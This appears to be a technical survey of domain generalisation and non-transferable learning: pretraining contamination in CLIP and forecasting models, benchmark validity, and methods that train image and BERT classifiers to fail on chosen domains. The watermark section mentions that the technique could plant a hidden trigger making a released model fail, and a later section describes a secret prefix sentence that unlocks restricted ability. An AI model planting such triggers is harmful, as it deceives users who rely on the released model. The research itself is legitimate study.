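Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two ways of training a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the source domains, while linear probing trains only the last layer. On Office-Home, linear probing was more accurate on average, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, the two were almost equal when the target was photographs, but on sketches fine-tuning reached 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. Fine-tuning therefore helped most where the target looked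 least like ImageNet.

They recommend pretraining without labels. After such pretraining, fine-tuning always beat linear probing on Office-Home, but this is weaker evidence that the leak has gone. Linear probing reached only 11.8% with SimCLR, one of these pretraining methods, so the representation may have been badly suited to a linear classifier.

Web-scale pretraining makes the problem worse. CLIP, a widely used model, learns to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions, and those images include sketches, paintings and clip art as well as photographs.

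Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested how much this matters by removing the target domain from pretraining. They started from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions such as drawings and paintings. They trained classifiers to sort about 200 million images, setting the thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to each type belonged to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and a separate set of 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, because several sets meant to contain renditions included photographs.

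They trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of equal size and obtained the following accuracies, in per cent, on the cleaned test sets.

| Pretraining data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

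When networks were trained without renditions, their accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while their accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The networks, training procedure and number of images were the same, so this is strong evidence that the higher accuracy depended on having renditions in the training data. Removing only near-copies of test images would not have been enough, because an earlier dataset filtered that way still contained at least 11 million renditions, and CLIP still did well when trained on it.

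The model did transfer to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for test sets with many classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. However, the relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images would probably not remove it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same of other domains but tested only this one.

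Teterwak and colleagues asked whether methods succeed only on DomainBed test images that pretraining had already matched to their correct classes. They used a CLIP model trained on LAION to give each test image an alignment score, the cosine similarity between its representation and that of a caption naming its correct class. A high score means that the pretrained model already associates the image with its label.

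1. Discard images that score below 0.15, many of which have the wrong label.
2. Discard images that score above 0.40, many of which contain the class name as written text.
3. Split the rest at 0.21 into well-aligned and poorly aligned images.

Each method was trained on the original source domains and then tested on each part of the target. The results are percentage accuracies, averaged over the five collections.

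| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Averaging weights during training (MPA) | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| Staying close to pretraining (CLIPood) | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) made CLIP perform worse on the full test sets. The best methods keep the network close to its pretrained state, and much of their advantage over ERM comes from avoiding this decline. They also learn something from the source domains, since CLIPood beats the original pretrained CLIP by 9 points on the poorly aligned images. But on those images, CLIPood is no better than a combination of two older methods, which reached 57.2%.

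The split exaggerates the failure somewhat. The alignment score uses the correct label, so a low score partly means that the image is hard for the pretrained model, and such images would be harder for any method. Even a model trained on the target reaches only 75.8% on them. On the poorly aligned part of Office-Home, CLIPood is slightly more accurate than the model trained on the target (63.9% against 61.9%), so its errors there don't indicate a failure of transfer. The gap on TerraIncognita, 19.9% against 83.2%, clearly does indicate one.

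The score also does not measure whether pretraining included similar images. Teterwak and colleagues tested that separately by finding the closest LAION image to each test image. The similarity between the two predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did. Having seen a similar image is evidently not enough if the model did not learn to connect it with the right label.

Web pretraining also covers some kinds of data poorly. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), pretrained models did well on changes of visual style, but the best of them reached 39.7% on first-person videos of kitchen tasks, compared with 59.8% for ERM trained on the source domains.

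### Why a later test date is not enough

A common way to avoid contamination is to test on data created after the model was trained. The model cannot have memorised these examples, but they may still come from a domain it saw in training.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined this in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* by comparing six pretrained time-series forecasting models with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. Every model received data up to the start of 2026 and predicted what followed. All the pretrained models had been released before then. The data came from five domains: Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. Wikipedia supplied daily, weekly and monthly series, making seven groups in total.

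Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. On electricity, a simple statistical method called Theta ranked first, though its lead was not statistically clear, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from the rest. The pretrained models' largest advantage was on weekly Wikipedia views, where the best had 28% less error than the best classical method. Wikipedia views also make up most of the data used to pretrain TimesFM, one of the two main model families in the study. Those training data end in late 2023, so the test used later data of the same kind.

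To check whether Wikipedia series simply suit pretrained models in general, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series, so that all six faced the same difficulties. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than Chronos models on 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on 754 series from the other domains. Chance is a very unlikely explanation ($p < 10^{-5}$).

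The effect is modest, and the evidence comes from one training collection and one matching domain. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that TimesFM's design might suit the sudden spikes in page views for reasons unrelated to its training data. LAION-Natural is better evidence that familiarity with a domain matters, because there the researchers changed the training data themselves. The forecasting study also has a practical implication for test design. To measure generalisation to a new domain, researchers must exclude that domain from pretraining, which they can do only if developers disclose what their pretraining data contain.

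### Accuracy on the line

Even a truly unseen target may not test whether a model relies on spurious cues, the problem that IRM and similar methods address. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data and found that accuracy on one usually rises almost linearly with accuracy on the other. This held for satellite images in FMoW and animals in iWildCam, across networks, settings and amounts of training data. The relationship was weaker for the tissue slides in Camelyon17.

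Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks contain the wrong shifts to reveal the problem with spurious cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of background, since cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand. Another interpretation is that such cues rarely matter in practice, so developers should simply maximise accuracy on familiar data.

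Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs, and a classifier using only the animal's shape is right 85% of the time everywhere. A classifier using only the background then scores 95% in training. If the background still matches in 90% of photographs from a new place, this classifier scores 90% there and again beats the shape classifier. Models that use a mixture of the two cues fall between them, so models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, even though some rely entirely on the background. If the background matches in only 40% of the new photographs, the order reverses, and models that score higher in training score lower in the new place. In this example, benchmark scores show the reliance on background only if the match falls below 85%.

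Salaudeen and colleagues prove a more general condition under which a strong positive correlation should not appear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show one, so they conclude that these benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious cues. ERM's success on them is therefore weak evidence against methods such as IRM, though it does not show that those methods work. ERM remains a sensible choice if the shifts in deployment resemble those in the benchmark. The later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break a previously reliable association.

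A positive line can also hide failures within a single test set. In the example above, suppose the background matches the animal in 98% of one half of the new photographs and 76% of the other half. The background classifier scores 87% overall and still beats the shape classifier, but it does 9 points worse than the shape classifier on the second half. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method of searching for such subsets. The search found groups of related images, sometimes more than half of a standard test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Because OODSelect looks for exactly this pattern, the size of these groups is more surprising than the fact that they exist.

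The correlation can be negative without such a search. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports negative correlations on several real datasets, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause them. Teney and colleagues point out that a study that picks its models by familiar accuracy will miss the best ones in such cases. Training-domain validation, the usual rule in DomainBed, picks models this way. Its good results there depend partly on the kinds of shift in the collections, and it fails on Coloured MNIST, the only collection built around a cue that reverses.

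Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious cues often do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well methods handle such cues. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own task, rather than by its average rank.

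## Training a model not to transfer

The main purpose of non-transferable learning (NTL) is to protect the owner of an expensive model. Training a good model takes data, computing power and expert tuning, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. *Model Barrier* (2023) points out that users can also save money by moving a model to a similar task its owner never licensed, and that this practice is common and hard to detect.

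### Proof of ownership and limits on use

Owners often prove that a model is theirs with a watermark, an unusual behaviour that they plant during training. A thief can sometimes erase it by training the model a little further or deleting some of its weights. Wang and colleagues propose using NTL to make the watermark harder to remove. The owner uses ordinary images as the source domain and the same images with a faint pattern as the domain where the model should fail. The pattern adds a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel in an even-numbered row or column. On MNIST, the resulting network classified 98.9% of plain images and 10.2% of marked ones correctly, while an ordinary network scored 99.5% on both. An owner who suspects theft can test the suspect model for this gap.

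Wang and colleagues tried six methods of removing the watermark, including retraining on 30% of the source data and deleting 70% of the weights. Accuracy on marked images stayed between 9.1% and 16.3% across eight datasets. None of these attacks retrained the model on correctly labelled marked images, so the test does not cover a thief who has discovered the pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could also use the technique to plant a hidden trigger that makes a released model fail.

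Earlier methods control use by encrypting the weights with a secret key or tying them to one device. They restrict who can run the model, but an authorised user can still apply it to any data, and a leaked key removes the protection. NTL instead restricts the data on which the model works. Wang and colleagues call this applicability authorisation.

### Reversing the information bottleneck

The NTL objective starts from the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good representation should keep. The theory uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if $b$ is equally likely to be yes or no and $a$ determines which.

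Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its label, $z$ its representation and $n$ the domain it comes from. In the version of the theory that Wang and colleagues use, an ideal representation has three properties:

- It keeps all the information that the input holds about the label, so $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$.
- It keeps as little other information about the input as possible, so $I(z;x)$ is small.
- It contains no information about the domain, so $I(z;n) = 0$.

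The last property is the invariance that many adaptation methods are designed to produce. Wang and colleagues instead try to make $I(z;n)$ large. They also stop minimising $I(z;x)$, because a representation that discards most of the input can hold less information about the domain.

Their Proposition 1 relates these quantities:

$$I(z;x) - I(z;y \mid n) \;\ge\; I(z;n).$$

Here $I(z;y\mid n)$ is the information that the representation gives about the label when the domain is already known. The proof takes two steps. The label and the domain influence the representation only through the input, so $z$ cannot contain more information about the pair $(y,n)$ than about $x$. The information about the pair then splits into a part about the domain and a part about the label given the domain:

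$$I(z;x) \;\ge\; I(z;y,n) \;=\; I(z;n) + I(z;y\mid n).$$

Wang and colleagues conclude that training should reduce the label information, $I(z;y\mid n)$. They reduce it only on the domain where the model should fail, because the model still needs label information on the source domain.

However, the proposition only raises the upper bound on domain dependence and does not guarantee that the representation depends on the domain at all. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two equally common domains, and the representation is a single bit. If the bit records the class, then $I(z;x)$ and $I(z;y\mid n)$ are both 1, and the upper bound on $I(z;n)$ is 0. If the bit records some detail unrelated to class or domain, $I(z;y\mid n)$ falls to 0 and the upper bound rises to 1, but the representation still contains no information about the domain.

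The next step in the argument is also weak. Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that increasing the model's loss reduces the label information in its representation, but a two-class model that always gives the wrong answer is a counterexample. Its loss is very high, yet reversing its answers recovers every label. The theory is therefore better read as motivation for the objective than as proof that it works.

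### The NTL objective

Wang and colleagues call the data on which they train the model to fail the auxiliary domain. In target-specified restriction, this is the target domain itself. With $L_S$ for the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss on the source and $L_A$ for the loss on the auxiliary domain, their initial objective is

$$L^*_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A).$$

Training minimises this quantity, so it lowers the source loss and raises the auxiliary loss. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$ and a cap of $\beta = 1$. The subtracted term reaches the cap when $L_A$ is 10, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Beyond that point, raising $L_A$ does not reduce the quantity any further, so training can focus on lowering the source loss.

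This version has a weakness that Wang and colleagues point out. The classifier $\Omega$ could learn to give wrong answers on the auxiliary domain while the feature extractor $\Phi$ still produced similar representations for both domains. A user with a few labelled target examples could then repair the model by retraining only the classifier. The final objective therefore includes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of representations:

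$$L_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_A\, L_{\text{dis}}), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min\big(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(\Phi(x_S), \Phi(x_A))\big),$$

with $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1$. Multiplying the two terms means that errors count for little unless the representations are also far apart. If $L_A$ is 5, for example, the subtracted term is 0 when the two domains have identical representations, 0.25 when $L_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.5, and 0.5 when $L_{\text{dis}}$ reaches its cap.

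The MMD term acts on domain dependence much more directly than Proposition 1 does. Wang and colleagues argue that $I(z;n)$ rises as the MMD approaches its maximum, assuming that the domains have equal sample sizes and symmetric distributions. They also used a domain classifier to estimate $I(z;n)$ during training on MNIST, and found that the estimate rose.

### Failing on domains absent from training

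Source-only restriction has no target data, so Wang and colleagues generate an auxiliary domain from the source. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

1. Train the generator to produce source-like images of any requested class, and the discriminator both to spot generated images and to predict the class.
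2. Freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move its images away from the source, measured by MMD, until they reach a chosen distance. A second loss term keeps the images recognisable as the requested class.
3. Repeat this for five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5.
4. At each distance, freeze different parts of the generator to produce images that differ from the source in four directions. Without this step, the generated domains might all change in the same way.
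5. Apply the NTL objective, with the generated images as the auxiliary domain.

The method trains a model to fail on a ring of nearby domains, in the hope that it will also fail on domains further away. The method does not guarantee this, because 20 combinations of distance and direction cannot represent every possible change to an image.

Wang and colleagues combine this method with a pattern like the one used to verify ownership. The authorised domain consists of source images with the pattern, and the auxiliary domain contains the unmarked source images plus generated images with and without the pattern. A network trained on MNIST reached 98.5% accuracy on marked MNIST images and averaged 13.0% on everything else. The restriction was weaker in other tests, where a network trained on marked MNIST-M images still reached 42.7% on marked MNIST images. The pattern is also easy to copy, and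 Wang and colleagues left the design of an unforgeable one to later work.

### Results on digits

The main experiments used a VGG-11 network pretrained on ImageNet, 8,000 training images from each source and three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns are averages over the four digit sets other than the source. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Source | Source: ordinary | Source: target-specified | Source: source-only | Others: ordinary | Others: target-specified | Others: source-only |
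|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 53.2 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| USPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 45.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| SVHN | 89.5 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 52.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| MNIST-M | 91.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| SYN-D | 97.2 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 52.0 | 9.6 | 20.2 |

Target-specified restriction brought target accuracy close to chance on almost every pair and lowered source accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. The largest drop was for models trained on MNIST-M and tested on MNIST, from 97.0% to 11.7%. Every MNIST-M image is an MNIST digit on a new background, so this is strong evidence that training can remove transfer even between closely related domains.

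Source-only restriction did nearly as well on average but was less dependable. The network trained on SYN-D still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training and 10.7% when MNIST was the specified target. A likely reason is that the generator varied SYN-D's noisy images and produced nothing close enough to a clean digit on a plain background.

The source-only version was also more sensitive to its settings. On VisDA, its accuracy outside the source ranged from 14.4% to 28.4% as $\alpha$ varied between 0.01 and 0.5, compared with 8.7% to 11.3% when the target was known. A developer who cannot test on the domains to be blocked would have no direct way to find the best $\alpha$.

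### Other ways to make a model fail

Hong and colleagues describe most later methods as variations on one objective, the source loss minus a weighted target loss. They distinguish methods that push the model away from the right answer from those that train it towards a chosen wrong answer. Pushing away can continue without limit and may not converge, while training towards a chosen answer usually converges better.

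**Unlabelled text.** Labels for the forbidden domain can be expensive, and Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, do without them. They train a BERT language model with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{DC}} - \lambda \min(c,\ \mathrm{MMD}),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the source. The domain loss $L_{\text{DC}}$ comes from a second classifier that predicts whether a text belongs to the source or the target. Domain-adversarial training uses a similar classifier but trains the features to confuse it, whereas here the features make its task easier.

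They tested the method on MultiNLI, a three-class task about how two sentences relate, with five genres as domains. Ordinary training on one genre gave 71.6% to 80.4% accuracy on the others. Restriction reduced this to 32.6% to 40.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on the training genre by about a point on average. The method worked almost equally well with or without target labels.

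Zeng and Lu explain the result with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, in which a larger divergence between domains raises the upper limit on target error. A higher limit allows more errors but does not cause them, so this explanation has the same gap as Proposition 1. Their observation that the model tends to fail by giving every target text the same label is more informative. This failure produces chance accuracy only if the classes are balanced; if 90% of the target texts had that label, the restricted model would score 90%.

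Zeng and Lu also added a secret key that restores access, in two versions. The first is a fixed sentence placed before the input. Training draws target texts with this sentence towards the source and pushes other target texts away. Adding the sentence raised average target accuracy from 36.0% to 69.7%, compared with about 75% for an unrestricted model. The second is a small adapter module with 99,000 parameters that makes target inputs resemble source inputs inside the network. It restored accuracy to 74.4%, so a restricted network can retain nearly all of its ability on the forbidden domain.

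**Isolation domains.** *Model Barrier* introduced CUTI-Domain, which builds an artificial domain as a barrier between authorised and unauthorised data. The method emphasises stylistic features found only in the authorised domain, so that the model fails when they are absent. *Say No to Freeloader* (2024) extends the approach in CUPI-Domain. When the target domain is unknown, both methods use images from Wang and colleagues' generator and add images with randomly altered styles.

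*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods based on statistical distance can learn accidental links between style and label. Its method, H-NTL, first separates an image's content, such as the shape of a dog, from its style, such as brushstrokes. It then trains the model to represent source images by their content and target images by their style. Style carries little information about the class, so predictions on target images should be poor, while predictions on source images keep the features they need. The source-only version creates new styles by blurring, sharpening and recolouring source images. The method depends on separating content from style cleanly, which is hard if style and class are correlated in the training data.

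*Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that trains the model towards a wrong class on target images. When those images are unlabelled, the algorithm in the paper's supplement adds one to the class number the model currently predicts and trains on the result, so an image that the model places in class 3 gets the label 4. The algorithm recalculates the prediction at every step, so the wrong label keeps changing. This should make the model less confident instead of teaching it a fixed swap, which a user who noticed the rule could undo by subtracting one from every answer. When only source data is available, the method trains on the worst case among distributions near the source.

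### Restricting the data instead of the model

All these methods require the owner to control how the model is trained. Someone who shares photographs or medical scans usually cannot control which models others run on them. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters the data themselves, turning them into "non-transferable examples" that only one authorised model can use.

The method works because many changes to a network's input do not affect the output of its first layer. Suppose the first layer of the authorised model adds two pixel values, 120 and 80. Raising the first by 30 and lowering the second by 30 leaves the sum at 200. In another model that subtracts the second value from the first, the same change raises the result from 40 to 100.

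For a real network with first-layer weights $W$, a singular value decomposition finds the input directions that $W$ shrinks to at most a small fraction $\tau$ of their size. The data owner adds random noise $\delta$ made only from these directions, so that

$$\|W(x+\delta) - Wx\| \;\le\; \tau\,\|\delta\|.$$

The noise barely changes the signal the authorised model receives, but it disrupts other models because their insensitive directions are different. The calculation requires access to the authorised model's first layer but no training, and altering an image takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

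On ImageNet, altering images for a ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other networks scored 0.1% or less on the same images. The method worked least well for SwinV2, whose accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7% while the other networks scored between 4.3% and 12.9%. Wang, Ma and colleagues also retrained unauthorised networks on altered CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, and accuracy stayed at about 11%. They retrained for only three passes through the data, so a longer attack, or one designed to estimate and remove the noise, might recover more accuracy.

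Non-transferable examples and NTL address different threats. With non-transferable examples alone, a user can still apply the authorised model to other data. NTL is meant to restrict that, but it doesn't stop someone from running a different model on the protected images.

### A common benchmark

Papers on restricting transfer have used different networks, datasets and settings, much as adaptation papers did. Hong and colleagues built NTLBench to compare the methods. It covers five methods, nine image collections with more than 116 domain pairs, and five families of networks. It also includes 15 attacks that train the finished model further, and none of the five methods withstood all 15.

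For the comparison before any attack, they used a VGG-13 network and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They paired each domain with the next in its collection and trained for up to 50 passes through the data. For each method, they tried five settings around the original values and chose the one with the best overall score on validation data:

$$\text{overall score} = \tfrac12\big(\text{source accuracy} + 100 - \text{target accuracy}\big).$$

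Each cell below gives source accuracy followed by target accuracy, in per cent. The table includes SOPHON, a method designed to resist later retraining.

| Collection | Ordinary | NTL | H-NTL | CUTI-Domain | CUPI-Domain | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 95.2 / 9.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 99.2 / 62.4 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 99.0 / 10.8 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 98.8 / 21.0 | 96.6 / 38.8 |
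| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 69.5 / 24.8 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 77.3 / 10.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 45.9 / 17.6 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 30.1 / 2.5 |
| VLCS | 79.9 / 56.9 | 78.0 / 27.1 | 79.2 / 42.7 | 78.3 / 26.7 | 77.5 / 29.5 | 79.4 / 29.5 |
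| PACS | 89.5 / 47.3 | 85.8 / 18.0 | 89.1 / 22.1 | 88.4 / 18.3 | 87.8 / 11.5 | 86.7 / 21.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 93.6 / 14.9 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 88.4 / 14.6 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 88.8 / 7.1 |
| Average | 83.0 / 43.0 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 79.0 / 15.3 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 69.6 / 10.4 | 74.4 / 18.1 |

On digits and VisDA, every method reduced target accuracy to near chance, and most lost little source accuracy. CUTI-Domain had the best average overall score, and H-NTL kept the most source accuracy.

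The methods did much worse on datasets with many classes. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, NTL reduced target accuracy by 8.5 points but source accuracy by 38, from 45.6% to 7.6%. CUPI-Domain's model was barely better than guessing on its own source domain. On the benchmark's overall score, the unrestricted model gets 67.9 on DomainNet, higher than all five restricted models, the best of which is H-NTL at 65.6. The score also understates how badly a model is broken, since a model that gets every example wrong still scores 50.

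The set-up may explain part of this collapse. The small network, using small images, was already weak on DomainNet, and the five settings tried, all near the original values, may not include a good one for its 345 classes.

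## How far the two aims are opposites

Papers on restriction usually present it as the reverse of adaptation and generalisation. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with the invariance that a good representation is supposed to have, and Hong and colleagues add that techniques for improving transfer can generally be used in reverse to prevent it. The argument behind this view has four steps:

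1. A model works on a new domain because it relies on features that the source and target share.
2. Adaptation and generalisation make the representation depend more on shared features and less on the domain.
3. Restriction makes the representation depend more on the domain.
4. Restriction is therefore adaptation or generalisation with a sign reversed.

Describing the two aims as opposites is accurate for several training objectives. It explains less reliably what determines accuracy on the target domain, and it leaves out what a user may do to the model after training.

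### Where the signs reverse

The reversal is easiest to see in methods that use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An adaptation method adds it to the source loss $L_S$, while a restriction method subtracts it up to a cap $c$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Adaptation:}\quad & L_S + \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(\Phi(x_S),\Phi(x_T)\big)\\
\text{Restriction:}\quad & L_S - \lambda\min\big(c,\ \mathrm{MMD}(\Phi(x_S),\Phi(x_T))\big)
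\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the form Zeng and Lu use, without their domain-classifier term. Wang and colleagues multiply the MMD by the target loss before subtracting it. Suppose all source representations sit at 0 on a number line and all target representations at 1. Moving the target representations to 1.1 raises the MMD from 1.26 to 1.40, which adaptation penalises and restriction rewards. Adaptation has an end point, where the two clusters coincide and the MMD is 0. Under restriction, moving the clusters further apart always raises the MMD a little more, which is one reason restriction needs a cap.

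The domain classifier's loss also has opposite signs under the two aims. Domain-adversarial training subtracts it from the quantity that the feature extractor minimises, while Zeng and Lu add it.

When the target is unknown, both fields simulate new domains and differ in the labels they attach. The generator of Wang and colleagues moves its images away from the source while keeping them recognisable as a given class. A developer could use the same images for generalisation by training on them with their correct labels, and Wang and colleagues cite four papers on single-source generalisation that also expand the training data by augmentation. Worst-case training gives an especially close parallel. With $\mathcal{Q}$ for a set of distributions near the source, the two objectives are

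$$\min_f\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y_{\text{wrong}})\big].$$

The first is distributionally robust optimisation. The second is the source-only part of Domain Specified Optimization, as Hong and colleagues describe it. The full method also includes ordinary training on the source. A blurred photograph of a cat has the label "cat" in the first objective and some other label in the second, so no model can do well on both. The objectives conflict over labels, and neither formula includes the distance between the domains' representations.

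### Domain dependence and target error

The argument is weakest in linking the representation to the target error. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on that error, so raising the bound does not necessarily raise the error.

For example, suppose a model's representations of photographs and sketches match, and it classifies both well. If the representation gains one more number, 0 for every photograph and 10 for every sketch, the domains become perfectly separable. The divergence between them is then at its maximum, and the upper limit on target error exceeds 100%. But if the classifier gives the new number no weight, every prediction stays the same, and so does the target error.

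A network can transfer well between domains even when its representation keeps them distinct. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied contrastive pre-training on unlabelled images from both domains, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different ones to random pairs of images. After fine-tuning on labelled source images, the networks matched or beat strong adaptation methods on four benchmarks, although nothing in the training brought the domains together. On DomainNet, two domains were about as easy to tell apart in the resulting representation as two classes. A classifier distinguished the domains with an error of 8%, compared with 14% after domain-adversarial training.

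Shen and colleagues explain this with a toy problem of clocks and butterflies, where the source is sketches and the target is photographs. In simplified form, the representation has two numbers:

| Image | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 1 |
| Butterfly sketch | −1 | 1 |
| Clock photograph | 1 | −1 |
| Butterfly photograph | −1 | −1 |

The second number is the same for every sketch, so a classifier fitted to sketches relies on the first number. It then classifies every photograph correctly, even though sketches and photographs are far apart. Pre-training produces this arrangement if random crops and colour changes are most likely to leave both the class and the domain of an image unchanged, and least likely to alter both.

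Estimates of these probabilities accounted for much of the variation in target accuracy on DomainNet ($R^2 = 0.78$). Pre-training on images chosen to make the probabilities less favourable lowered target accuracy by 4% to 16%, compared with pre-training on random samples of the same size. The second result is better evidence for the explanation because Shen and colleagues changed the supposed cause.

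Separating the domains often causes failure. Zeng and Lu brought target accuracy close to chance without using target labels, probably because their classifier had no training in the region where the target texts ended up. Whether separation does harm depends on its direction. Moving the sketches across the classifier's decision boundary changes its answers, but moving them along an axis it ignores does not.

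The opposite combination also exists. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, the two domains match perfectly and a perfect source classifier is wrong about every target input. All four combinations are therefore possible:

| Representations | High target accuracy | Low target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Domains matched | Successful domain-adversarial adaptation | The one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues |
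| Domains separate | Contrastive pre-training | Non-transferable learning |

Galstyan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for generalisation, that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The lower bound on error that Zhao and colleagues prove for domains with different label frequencies is highest when the domains' representations match, so a developer who wanted a theoretical guarantee of errors would have reason to match them. NTL pushes the representations apart, which removes this particular guarantee.

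Domain matching can also be used to restrict transfer. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, wanted a version of CLIP that had forgotten DomainNet. They used the gradient reversal layer from domain-adversarial training to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Compared with training on the captioned images alone, this lowered accuracy on the six DomainNet domains by 7 to 14 points, with accuracy on sketches falling from 57.2% to 45.5%. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell by about 4 points, so the forgetting was only partly selective. Matching images to noise destroys information about their class, whereas adaptation uses the same method to match them to labelled images of the same objects, which can preserve that information.

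### Generalisation that keeps domain information

Step 2 of the argument also implies that removing more domain information should improve generalisation. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, tested this on one split of PACS by increasing the weight on a term that matches the source domains class by class. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the source domain from the representation. With three source domains and seven classes, random guessing would get the domain right about 33% of the time and the class about 14%.

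| Weight on matching | Accuracy in naming the source domain (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

A little matching helped, although the domain could still be identified from the best model about 90% of the time. Removing nearly all the domain information brought target accuracy close to chance. The strongest setting probably reduced accuracy on the source domains too, which would make it a failed model rather than one with restricted transfer. But it shows that increasing the adaptation term can lower target accuracy as much as reversing it.

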